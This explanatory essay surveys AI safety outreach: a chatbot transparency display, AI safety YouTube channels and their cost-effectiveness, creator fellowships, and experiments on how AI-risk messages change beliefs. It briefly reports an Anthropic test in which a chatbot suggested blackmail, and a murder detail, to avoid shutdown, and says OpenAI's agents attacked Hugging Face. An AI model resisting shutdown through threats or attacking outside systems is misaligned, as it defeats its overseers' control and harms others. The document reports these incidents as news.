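TalkTuner's estimates of the user aren't meant to track errors, so there is little reason to expect them to help people judge whether an answer about tax law is correct. They are better suited to questions such as whether the chatbot would have answered a man differently.

Researchers could test a display by showing some people real readings and others readings copied from a different conversation, then counting how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. If both versions changed people's decisions in the same way, the effect would come from the display's appearance. This is a realistic worry because Sharma and colleagues, as cited by Palod and colleagues, found that people who saw only one kind of explanation considered unfaithful ones as trustworthy as genuine ones.

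### The case for transparency without better decisions

Besides improving users' decisions, a reason to show how a system works is to let people challenge decisions made about them. If a bank's model refuses somebody a loan because it has the wrong income on file, an explanation might not help the bank's staff predict who will repay, but it would let the applicant find the mistake and challenge it. European data protection law reflects this interest. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that it requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made by algorithms.

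Transparency can also help many people when only a few examine the system. TalkTuner's users found biased answers by changing the chatbot's estimate of them, and a journalist or regulator who did the same could make the problem public. If the company then fixed it, customers who never opened the display would benefit too. Users may also want to know what a company's software infers about them, and they can object to those inferences whether or not knowing about them helps them judge the software's answers.

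These reasons support making the information available, but not necessarily putting it next to every answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues question the assumption that showing a model's workings by default can only help. A company could offer the full display to anyone who asks for it and reserve the chat window for warnings that have passed the kind of test described above. The company would gain less commercially from this than from showing the display by default, because a display that makes people trust a chatbot more is good for business even when the chatbot is wrong.

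## Video creators and social platforms

A display of a chatbot's internal state could reach only that chatbot's users, while a popular video can reach millions of people who have never wondered what happens inside a model. AI safety organisations now pay for such videos, train people to make them, and debate whether the videos are worth the money.

### The main channels

By 2025 Robert Miles had been making videos about AI safety for about ten years, mostly talking to the camera, on his own channel and as a guest on the computer science channel Computerphile. Rational Animations explains similar ideas in animated films and had received about $4.4 million in grants. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours was new to video in 2025 when its channel AI in Context covered *AI 2027*, a forecast told as a story in which AI development races out of control. The video cost about $126,000, more than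 half of it for staff time. Drew Spartz runs Species, which has moved from covering industry news to dramatising ways that superhuman AI could take over.

These costs come from *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, in which Chen and Abramovitch (2025) tried to work out what donors get for their money. Austin Chen helps run Manifund, a website that funds such projects, and Marcus Abramovitch recommends grants there. Several creators supplied or disputed figures in comments on the forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*.

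| Channel or video | Audience | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles's own channel | 46.4 million minutes watched | September 2025 |
| Rational Animations | About 22 million views | September 2025 |
| AI in Context, nearly all from one video | About 4.5 million views | September 2025 |
| Siliconversations (animated explainers) | 150,000 subscribers | 2026 |
| Species | More than 300,000 subscribers | April 2026 |
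| SciShow, one sponsored episode | 1.8 million views | April 2026 |

The second and third figures are rough, because they are based on each channel's costs and one reader's calculation of its views per dollar. Minutes, views and subscribers also measure different things, so the table can't be used to rank the channels.

Some widely watched videos about language models have little to do with safety. Grant Sanderson's mathematics channel, 3Blue1Brown, uses animation to show how a transformer turns text into predictions. *Meet the fellows*, which introduces the current trainees on a programme for creators, describes a software engineer who recently left Oracle and wants to build "the 3Blue1Brown of AI safety" with explainers on interpretability. The video lessons that did worse than Transformer Explainer suggest that good animation may not be enough.

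### Borrowing an audience

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, has reached far more viewers by sponsoring other creators' videos than through its own YouTube channel. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a *Washington Post* investigation of such sponsorships reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million, and the sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, drew 1.8 million.

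The Future of Life Institute launched a programme in 2025 to fund digital media about AI safety. It had backed 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Advocates have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers.

This is a change of strategy. Over the previous decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade universities, think tanks and governments to take the risk of human extinction seriously. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, now describes a "massive awareness gap with the public". But polls suggest the bigger problem is that people don't treat the risk as a priority, and more views may not change that.

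### From a clip to a career

Creators and funders often think of video outreach as a funnel. A short clip introduces viewers to the subject, and a longer video explains it. Most viewers leave early, but a few go on to take a course, donate or look for a job in the field.

Michael Trazzi, who interviews AI researchers on his channel The Inside View and posts clips on TikTok, published figures for his most popular clip, which had 1.4 million views. TikTok reported that 15.5% of viewers, or about 217,000 people, watched all of it, though its retention graph showed closer to 10% still watching at the end. About 11,000 people followed his account, equal to 0.8% of the views, though followers don't necessarily watch more of his videos.

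Asking viewers to do one specific thing can get more of them to act. A Siliconversations video made with ControlAI, *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, urged people to email their representatives. Trazzi reports about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. Rational Animations also worked with ControlAI and has a far bigger audience, but its video produced fewer emails. Trazzi attributes the difference to Siliconversations devoting the whole video to the request, whereas most creators discuss AI risk in general and put a link below the video. The emails may have had limited influence, though, since a message that takes 17 seconds to send is probably close to a form letter.

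The forum discussion offers mostly anecdotes about the later steps. Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people, mainly at a San Francisco workspace called Mox and a regular social evening, which AI safety creators they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they work in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch concedes that this sample leans towards people already close to AI safety, so it can't show how many of Miles's viewers went on to work in the field.

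*Stop chasing views* argues that people are more likely to donate or sign letters consistently after about 25 hours of engagement, and recommends that creators send viewers to an introductory course. Few people would watch 25 hours of video on one subject, which is 150 ten-minute videos. A course seems a more realistic way to reach that total, but it requires much more commitment than tapping on a video.

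Short clips might help indirectly. One commenter suggested that watching a clip prompts the platform to recommend more videos about AI safety, so viewers don't have to search for them. This is plausible, and a platform could easily test it, but the commenter had no data.

### The price of a minute

Chen and Abramovitch wanted a measure that would let donors compare channels, as charity evaluators compare health programmes. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. For a given video or channel, the number of these minutes per dollar is

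(*V* × *L* × *w* × *Q*ₐ × *Q*_f × *Q*_m) / *C*

*V* is the number of views, *L* is the video's length in minutes and *w* is the share of it that the average viewer watches. Abramovitch assumed *w* was 33% where creators didn't supply their own data. Multiplying *V*, *L* and *w* gives plain viewer-minutes. *C* is the cost, including the market value of unpaid work, minus any income from advertising and sponsors.

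The three *Q*s are judgements. *Q*ₐ is the importance of the audience, with 1 for a random person in the world. Abramovitch expected most values to fall between 1 and 10 but suggested a billion for an audience of only the US president. *Q*_f, for fidelity, covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. Abramovitch set the average Miles video at 1, so a video scores 0.5 if he would trade two minutes of it for one minute of Miles. *Q*_m is how closely the message matches what the donor wants to say, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

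Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles at a cost of about $1 million ($100,000 a year for ten years), or 31.6 unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Miles's audience got a weight of 12, and his fidelity is 1 by definition. His total weight also seems to have been 12, which implies a message weight of 1. Multiplying 31.6 by 12 gives about 380 adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

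Before weighting, Miles gets roughly four times as many viewer-minutes per dollar as advertising does. Abramovitch calculated that a dollar would buy about eight viewer-minutes if spent on promoting an existing YouTube video or on a Super Bowl advertisement, and ten if spent on paying people the world's average wage to watch. After weighting, Miles is above the 150 to 300 weighted viewer-minutes per dollar that Abramovitch considers typical of good AI safety channels. His place near the top therefore depends almost entirely on the judgement that one of his viewers is worth 12 average people.

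Abramovitch defended that number by pointing out that the average American earns about seven times the world average, and that Miles's viewers tend to be technically minded. He said income was only a crude guide, because he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. This preference makes sense for recruiting researchers but much less sense for winning public support, since the developer's vote counts as much as the student's.

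### Creators dispute their scores

Miles replied that Abramovitch had overestimated his funding and underestimated his audience. His grants totaled about $300,000. His channel's actual watch time was 46.4 million minutes, and his Computerphile videos had added an estimated 97.3 million.

| Estimate for Miles | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Per dollar | With audience weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
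| Original | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 380 |
| Actual watch time on his channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 560 |
| Same, counting grants only | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 1,860 |
| With Computerphile, counting grants only | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,750 |

The last row is too generous, because it includes Computerphile's viewers without Computerphile's costs. Counting only grants also leaves out the cost of Miles's unpaid years. The first correction seems sound, but it raises his score by less than half.

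Abramovitch had estimated the watch time for Trazzi's TikTok clips from views and an average length, and Trazzi said the result was about ten times too low. He also objected to the cost of $24,000, since he had worked only four weeks on a grant of $2,000 a week. With Trazzi's own figures, his score rose from 18 to 389.

Abramovitch defended the costing, saying that Trazzi had been posting clips for 13 weeks, so the correct cost was $26,000, even higher than the original figure. He argued that if unpaid work were left out, any creator could look efficient for a while by not taking a salary. Trazzi did not dispute the $26,000 and recalculated with 4.15 million viewer-minutes, which gave about 160 per dollar. Based on their exchange, Trazzi was right about the watch time and Abramovitch was right about the cost.

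The quality weights matter even more. Trazzi described the figures 18 and 389 as quality-adjusted, but he later compared 160 unadjusted viewer-minutes with the same 18, so all three figures seem to be unadjusted. Abramovitch gave the clips a total weight of 0.1, which would reduce 160 to 16. Trazzi first chose a weight of 2, then lowered it to 1 after another reader objected, which leaves 160 unchanged. Their weights for the same clips therefore differ by a factor of ten, about as much as the error in the data.

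Trazzi found problems with the figures for other channels too. The 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to its whole YouTube channel, including about 12 million for three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. He estimated that the podcast itself had closer to one million. Viewers watched his own most popular podcast episodes for an average of 12% of their length, compared with the 33% Abramovitch had assumed.

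### Are minutes worth counting?

One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of mosquito nets a malaria charity hands out. Nets matter to donors only because they prevent some cases of malaria. Watching a video likewise has no value in itself, but nobody has established how much learning or action to expect from it, whereas the effect of nets is known.

Another commenter, who makes interactive training videos, pointed out that YouTube doesn't record whether viewers understood anything. He thought an honest title for the analysis would mention cost per view instead of cost-effectiveness, and he recommended videos that stop to ask viewers questions. He cited research on his own interactive resuscitation course, in which learners did 29% better than people trained face to face on a test six months later. He has an obvious interest in the method, but the AI safety channels have no delayed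 test of their own.

The measure also adds up minutes regardless of how they are divided among viewers. In a plan for training creators, Mox estimated that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes, so 25 hours of attention costs $12.50. That would be a bargain if one person watched for all 25 hours, but the same total could come from 1,500 people who each watched for a minute and forgot what they saw.

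The measure favours long videos if the first minute matters more than the hundredth. A commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, which put Trazzi's clips first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context. Abramovitch doubted that anyone had ever acted because of a video lasting a minute or less. Spartz supported him, estimating that views of short videos earn 10 to 100 times less from advertising than views of long ones because viewers of short videos seldom buy what the creator recommends. Spartz makes long videos himself, but advertisers have no reason to favour him, so their prices are decent evidence about who buys a product, though weaker evidence about who changes career.

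A comparison of existing channels also leaves out the ones that failed. A donor who funds ten beginners pays for all ten, including those who give up, so the average return on new creators is probably lower than the return on well-known channels. AI in Context's team expected its next video to do worse than its hit.

### Training new creators

Abramovitch warned that the analysis shouldn't cause large shifts in funding, but Manifund still found it encouraging. *Find funding fast* describes "marveling at the cost-effectiveness" of AI safety videos and wishing for a training programme for TikTok creators, although short videos were not among the most cost-effective in the analysis. Akshyae Singh and Chen then set up the Frame Fellowship in San Francisco, which Manifund, Mox and a group called Explainable presented. ControlAI was one of its partners, according to a fellow's appeal on Manifund.

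The Frame Fellowship's first group met from January to March 2026. Singh reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the programme chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. Miles and Spartz were among the mentors. For eight weeks, at least 60% of what the fellows published had to concern AI's effects on society, including workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The advertisement, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing and a stipend, though one fellow was raising money on Manifund for his travel and living costs.

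The fellows produced more than 260 pieces, which received an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 each. Four episodes like the sponsored SciShow one would have reached a similar total. Singh also says that many fellows' audiences grew between two and twelve times, and that 60% later received funding or contracts from organisations including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. These are all the programme's own figures, and they include neither the watch time nor the costs needed to score it on the measure that helped inspire it.

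The best argument for the fellowship may be that it could reach people who would never subscribe to Species, by helping creators like Janet Oganah make better videos. Oganah, who posts as JatGPT, told the *Post* that about 70% of her audience are women and that many viewers come from the African diaspora. When she talks about AI, she focuses mainly on jobs, which surveys suggest worry people more than extinction does.

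A second group of 14 fellows began in September 2026 and will finish on 15 November. It is more professional than the first, with former BBC, CNN and CNBC journalists, and it places several fellows inside AI safety organisations to publicise their work. One investigative journalist will work with The Midas Project to make videos about holding AI companies to account.

Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long camp in Berkeley in July 2026, was much less polished. Aella, a writer and sex worker, and Ronny Fernandez organised it, with part of the money coming from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes nearly 60 participants living rent-free at a conference centre. Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow* adds that they were to receive $2,000 each, and that people online suspected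 a catch. (The headline refers to a question on the application form.)

Participants had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. It could be about anything, as long as it wasn't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed". If all 60 had lasted the month, they would have published about 1,860 videos, many of them unrelated to AI. The organisers wanted this range of subjects because they worried that participants would pose as believers to impress their mentors. Fernandez said such a programme turns into an "indoctrination camp" unless its organisers make a serious effort to prevent that.

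The organisers also hoped that some participants would become famous and stay friendly. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," said keltan, an organiser who works for the institute. The number of views in July is weak evidence of whether that plan will work, because it depends on a participant becoming famous and then agreeing to help, possibly years later.

### Who pays, and whether viewers know

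David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that donors had manufactured public distrust of the technology through a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). Sponsored videos can't explain much of that distrust, because the sponsorships and creator funds described here date from 2025 onwards, after most of the rise in concern that Pew recorded. But Sacks was also talking about donations to think tanks and campaigns, which started much earlier, so the timing doesn't settle all of his claim. On his own side, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and other technology interests are also spending heavily on campaigns to limit regulation.

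Viewers still have good reason to want to know who paid for a video. A creator can name the sponsor of a single episode, but viewers might still assume that the presenter agrees with the message. Green accepted ControlAI's sponsorship for SciShow, yet he told the *Post* that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He says he wants viewers to hear a range of views, and he has also interviewed critics of AI hype without sponsorship.

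Training programmes make disclosure harder. A creator who spent a month as an advocacy group's guest owes viewers some explanation when posting about AI during that month, but it's less obvious what to say a year later in an unsponsored video. The problem grows if the creator hopes for another grant. Some of Frame's partners later fund its fellows, so a fellow who concluded that the risks were exaggerated might reasonably expect fewer contracts. This is a bigger problem for the journalists in the second group, because audiences expect reporters to be independent of the organisations they cover.

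### "Murder" instead of "blackmail"

Spartz told Frame's fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, it reached 10 million views. YouTube might have started recommending the video anyway, so one case can't prove that the word made the difference, but Spartz believes it did, and he was teaching other creators what works.

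The new title had some basis in the research, but it put the most frightening detail where even people who never watched the video would see it, with no room to explain that researchers had set up the situation as a test. This matters because most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026. OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face, which made loss of control much less hypothetical but didn't show that extinction was close.

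Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade, gave the fellows the opposite reason for using strong language. He used to lose people with technical terms, and now he tells strangers in bars, "I think we might all die." If he believes this, softening it would mislead them. But viewers can't tell whether a creator is frightened or has noticed that fear attracts clicks, and both may be true of a successful creator.

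The new title would improve the score on Chen and Abramovitch's measure in two ways. More views mean more viewer-minutes and more advertising income, which reduces the cost. (The formula stops working for a channel that covers all its costs, because its cost is then zero. Abramovitch admits that the profitable podcast Cognitive Revolution "somewhat breaks" it.) None of the three quality weights requires the message to be true, so a false claim could score well if the video conveyed it clearly and the donor liked it. Donors can mark down inaccurate videos, but only if they notice the errors. Trazzi had been drafting his own spreadsheet for comparing creators before the analysis came out, and accuracy was one of his three main criteria.

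## What messages about AI risk do to people's beliefs

After Drew Spartz put "murder" in his video's title, he could see how many people watched, but not what they believed afterwards. Researchers study how messages affect beliefs by showing people articles, headlines or videos about AI risk and asking about their views. Academics run some of these tests, and organisations that want to use the messages run others.

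### How a message experiment works

In a well-designed experiment, researchers randomly assign people either to see the message or to join a control group, which sees something unrelated or nothing. Everyone answers the same questions straight away and again some weeks later. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the message.

Without a control group, researchers can only compare people's answers before and after they see a message about AI risk. People may change an answer because the first round of questions made them think about AI. Even with a control group, people who have just read an alarming article may say what they guess the researchers expect. Asking again weeks later helps, since an effect that lasts is more likely to be a real change of mind.

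Averages can also hide opposite movements. Suppose researchers show a video to 50 liberals and 50 conservatives, use another 100 people as the control group, and measure concern from 0 to 10. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals who saw the video | 5.0 | 7.0 | +2.0 |
| Conservatives who saw the video | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Everyone who saw the video | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
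| Control group | 5.0 | 5.2 | +0.2 |

The video made liberals much more concerned and conservatives less concerned, so average concern rose by only 0.3 more in the video group than in the control group. A campaigner who saw only the average might drop the video even though it works well on liberals, or show it to conservatives and make them less concerned.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard book event in March 2026, taken before and after Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject and fell by 4 points among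 the 10 who called themselves experts.

Only two of the experts changed their answers, so the fall in the experts' ratings could easily be chance. People also rated their prior familiarity with the subject after the event, when being persuaded might have made them feel they had known little before. The event had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and the speaker helped write the study. The study's headline figure, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median answer moved up by only one range.

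### Warnings about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants more people to know about existential risks, ran an early test of messages about AI risk in December 2022. Its paper *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, with larger rises for videos than for articles. The test had no control group.

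The study also reports that awareness increased in 40% of participants, meaning they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time. But this measure doesn't subtract people who moved AI down the list, so it would show some increase even if everyone had changed their answers at random.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. It reports three randomised experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone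 would not affect the results.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These rises are 6% to 7% of the scale's length, about the same as the 6.8 points out of 100 that the Existential Risk Observatory found. The questions were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is some reason to think the Observatory's lack of a control group didn't create most of its result. The rise was smaller on a ten-point version of the question, and was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

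A message's tone may also affect beliefs. For her master's dissertation at Oxford, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna had 1,200 Americans read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing about AI risk. The frightening article raised people's perception of the risk most, increasing the share who called it extremely high from 2% to 9%, although readers found the article less credible. She tested only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the result, and she urges caution about her statistics.

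In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophe and other severe harms. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and trusted safety testing less. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about humans losing control of AI.

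The first of these changes is the most convincing because participants answered the same question both times. The questions about safety testing were different before and after, so some of that change could come from the wording. Four other groups answered the same questions after reading neutral articles. Comparing the Doomsday group with them could have shown whether the wording was responsible, but the researchers tested only the change within the Doomsday group. In the other groups, describing AI in human terms, for example as "thinking", made little difference. A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person, at least after one sitting.

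### Do these warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. They designed their experiments to test this claim, which critics of the warnings often make. Every group in the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones. In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 on a five-point scale.

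In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third experiment found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The third deserves more weight because it was larger and asked each person about every harm on the list, whereas the second asked about one harm picked at random. Even so, the phrase "do not distract" in the title is a little stronger than the results support.

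People can also rate two dangers at nine out of ten without giving up anything, whereas the critics are mostly worried about scarce resources such as research money, newspaper space and regulators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individual readers but says they leave open what happens in institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require tracking what regulators and funders did as warnings about extinction became more common, which an experiment with headlines can't do.

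### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, ran the study with partners. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

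Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, which was strongest among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst. Each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it, and one unpopular message accounted for much of the mental health theme's poor result.

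Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Differences in study design explain much of the apparent conflict between this conclusion and the experiments in which warnings about extinction raised concern. A ranking measures which messages people prefer rather than whether they change minds, so even the lowest-ranked message can make people more worried.

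People in the other experiments also had to read what researchers gave them, but outside a study they can scroll past it. If people avoid reminders of death, extinction warnings could persuade most readers and still fail because few people read them. Researchers could test this by letting people choose which headlines to open and then measuring their beliefs.

Messages about jobs may also be less useful to campaigners than the ranking suggests. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger of losing them to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People who do become politically active about jobs might ask for better unemployment benefits rather than tests of dangerous models. The researchers expect concern about everyday harms to create demand for wider safety rules, but they didn't test whether it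 does.

There is less evidence on misuse. Johanna's articles covered both misuse and loss of control, so her results can't separate their effects. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* mentions a large study by a British group in which messages about extinction largely failed, while messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage did better. That fits the ranking, but it is a second-hand account by a critic of the campaigners.

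### Who gives the warning

The heads of AI companies are among the best-known people warning about AI, but listeners have reasons to doubt them. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling attributes their warnings partly to fundraising and "probably a little part ego". Paul Keary, who runs a consultancy, told Axios that some executives see them as genuine concern.

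Focus groups in July 2026 suggest that political views affect how people respond to messages about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a research firm's test of a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the script fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to participants.

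The firm can't credit the story alone, because it also changed other parts of the script and didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users hadn't believed about themselves, and openly acknowledged that the risks sound like a Hollywood movie. But most participants had not heard of the attack before, and many were horrified. The attack barely moved national polls over the summer, possibly because many people didn't know about it.

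*AI x-risk in the news*, a study by Existential Risk Observatory, concludes that reputable news outlets may be more effective at raising concern about AI risk. In April 2023, 350 Americans each saw one of seven news items. Concern rose by 1.3 to 1.5 points out of 10 for items from *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, which most participants trusted, and by 0.7 to 0.9 for two items from Fox News, which fewer trusted.

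That conclusion is shaky because the outlets carried different items. *Time* published two, and the average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 11 points after Yudkowsky's article but only about 4 after the other, a difference that can't be due to the outlet. The Fox News video raised the estimate by about 8 points, as much as *The Economist*'s item did.

A randomised experiment on a different AI issue found that the messenger hardly mattered. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans short texts about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of that effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. But the journalist was reporting scientists'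 findings, so the two messengers were not very different.

AI scientists may have less authority than other scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans view them more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because people doubt their prudence. That could make a warning from an AI scientist less credible, or more credible if it sounds like an admission.

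Researchers have studied politicians and video creators less. Zhang (2026) showed 635 Chinese adults a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources, including governments, AI companies and popular science influencers. Zhang has released the raw data, but only about 53 people saw each of the 12 versions of the post, too few to detect small differences.

### Academic studies and advocates' tests

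Most of the academic studies compared people with a randomised control group, while none of the advocates' tests did.

| Test | Run by | Participants | Randomised control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Academics | 10,800 in the US and Britain | Yes |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Academics | 2,142 in the US | Yes |
| Johanna | Master's student | 1,200 in the US | Yes |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | Academics | 97 in the US | Not used in the analysis |
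| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | Advocates | 500 in the US and the Netherlands | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | Advocates | 350 in the US | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Harvard teacher and an advocate | 89 at one event | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Advocates | 1,063 in the US | No, a ranking of messages |
| Engagious | Research firm | US focus groups | No |

Organisations have a reason to publish results that favour the messages they plan to use. Their findings don't look obviously inflated compared with academic ones, but they conflict on warnings about extinction. The Observatory presents these warnings as effective, while the Seismic Foundation calls them the weakest theme, and each result supports the approach of the organisation that published it.

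### Whether belief leads to anything

None of these reports describes a follow-up survey weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held here, about 3.4 of its 6.8 points would remain. But in ordinary life people see both repeated and competing messages, so the lasting effect may be larger or smaller than a single reading suggests.

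Messages about AI risk change people's support for policies less than their beliefs. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the negative text changed people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised their support for regulating AI companies by only 5 points, on scales of equal length. It also reduced how much they intended to use AI by 9 points. All three of Johanna's articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it most, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article most increased support for a six-month pause in development.

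People may not need to believe in catastrophic AI risks to support safety rules. Participants in Engagious's first round of focus groups backed six proposals, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general.

The evidence is weakest on whether these messages lead people to act. Readers of Johanna's frightening and hopeful articles were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk within six months, but nobody checked whether they did. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI, but their article concentrates on beliefs. The 2,000 emails that followed the Siliconversations video were real actions, but there was no comparison group,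 so nobody knows how many would have been sent anyway.

Fear doesn't seem to have paralysed people in these studies, since frightened readers were more willing to support a pause and to talk about the subject. Fatigue is harder to judge because none of the experiments repeated its warnings over weeks or months. Trippenbach and colleagues note that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through three years of prominent warnings, but people may never have been interested in the first place. One sign against fatigue is that more people now name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports 34% in 2026, up from 24% in December 2025.

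Messages about AI risk might still make people fatalistic. People who read the Doomsday packet became gloomier about AI and less confident that testing could make it safer, but Hou and colleagues didn't ask whether they thought anything else would help. In Johanna's study, people who believed regulation would work were more likely to support it, so a message that leaves people frightened and doubtful of every remedy could defeat its own purpose. Some liberals in the August focus groups already had such doubts, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" They liked the proposed rules but expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly.

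## Petitions, advertising, films and protests

Signing a petition is the easiest way to respond to a new worry about AI. It takes a minute, but the campaigner then has the harder job of getting the signatures to someone who can act on them. Films and advertisements at first require only attention, while a protest takes an afternoon.

### What a signature does

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Diario TI (2026) stresses that the statement doesn't call for a ban on AI in general. In *Protect what's human*, Combs lists Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former adviser Susan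 Rice and the conservative activist Steve Bannon among the signers. Such an unusual mix of names attracts press coverage, but the statement doesn't specify who should impose the ban, so no particular government or organization has to respond.

The British government responds to any petition on Parliament's website that reaches 10,000 signatures, and MPs consider a debate on any that reaches 100,000. One user, Woolley, petitioned there for a global agreement banning superintelligence, but had only 63 signatures by June 2026.

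*The Human Statement*, an online petition run by Ekō, had 340,000 signatures by early September, about a third of its target. It is a short public version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which more than 300 organisations had signed by July. The declaration came out of a New Orleans meeting of about 90 political, religious and union leaders, whom the Future of Life Institute invited without telling them who else was coming. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, the institute deliberately left out the AI industry. The declaration had to be general for both Bannon and the president of a teachers' union to sign it. Ekō's version is general too, and hardly anyone would object to its call for AI that people can understand, guide and override.

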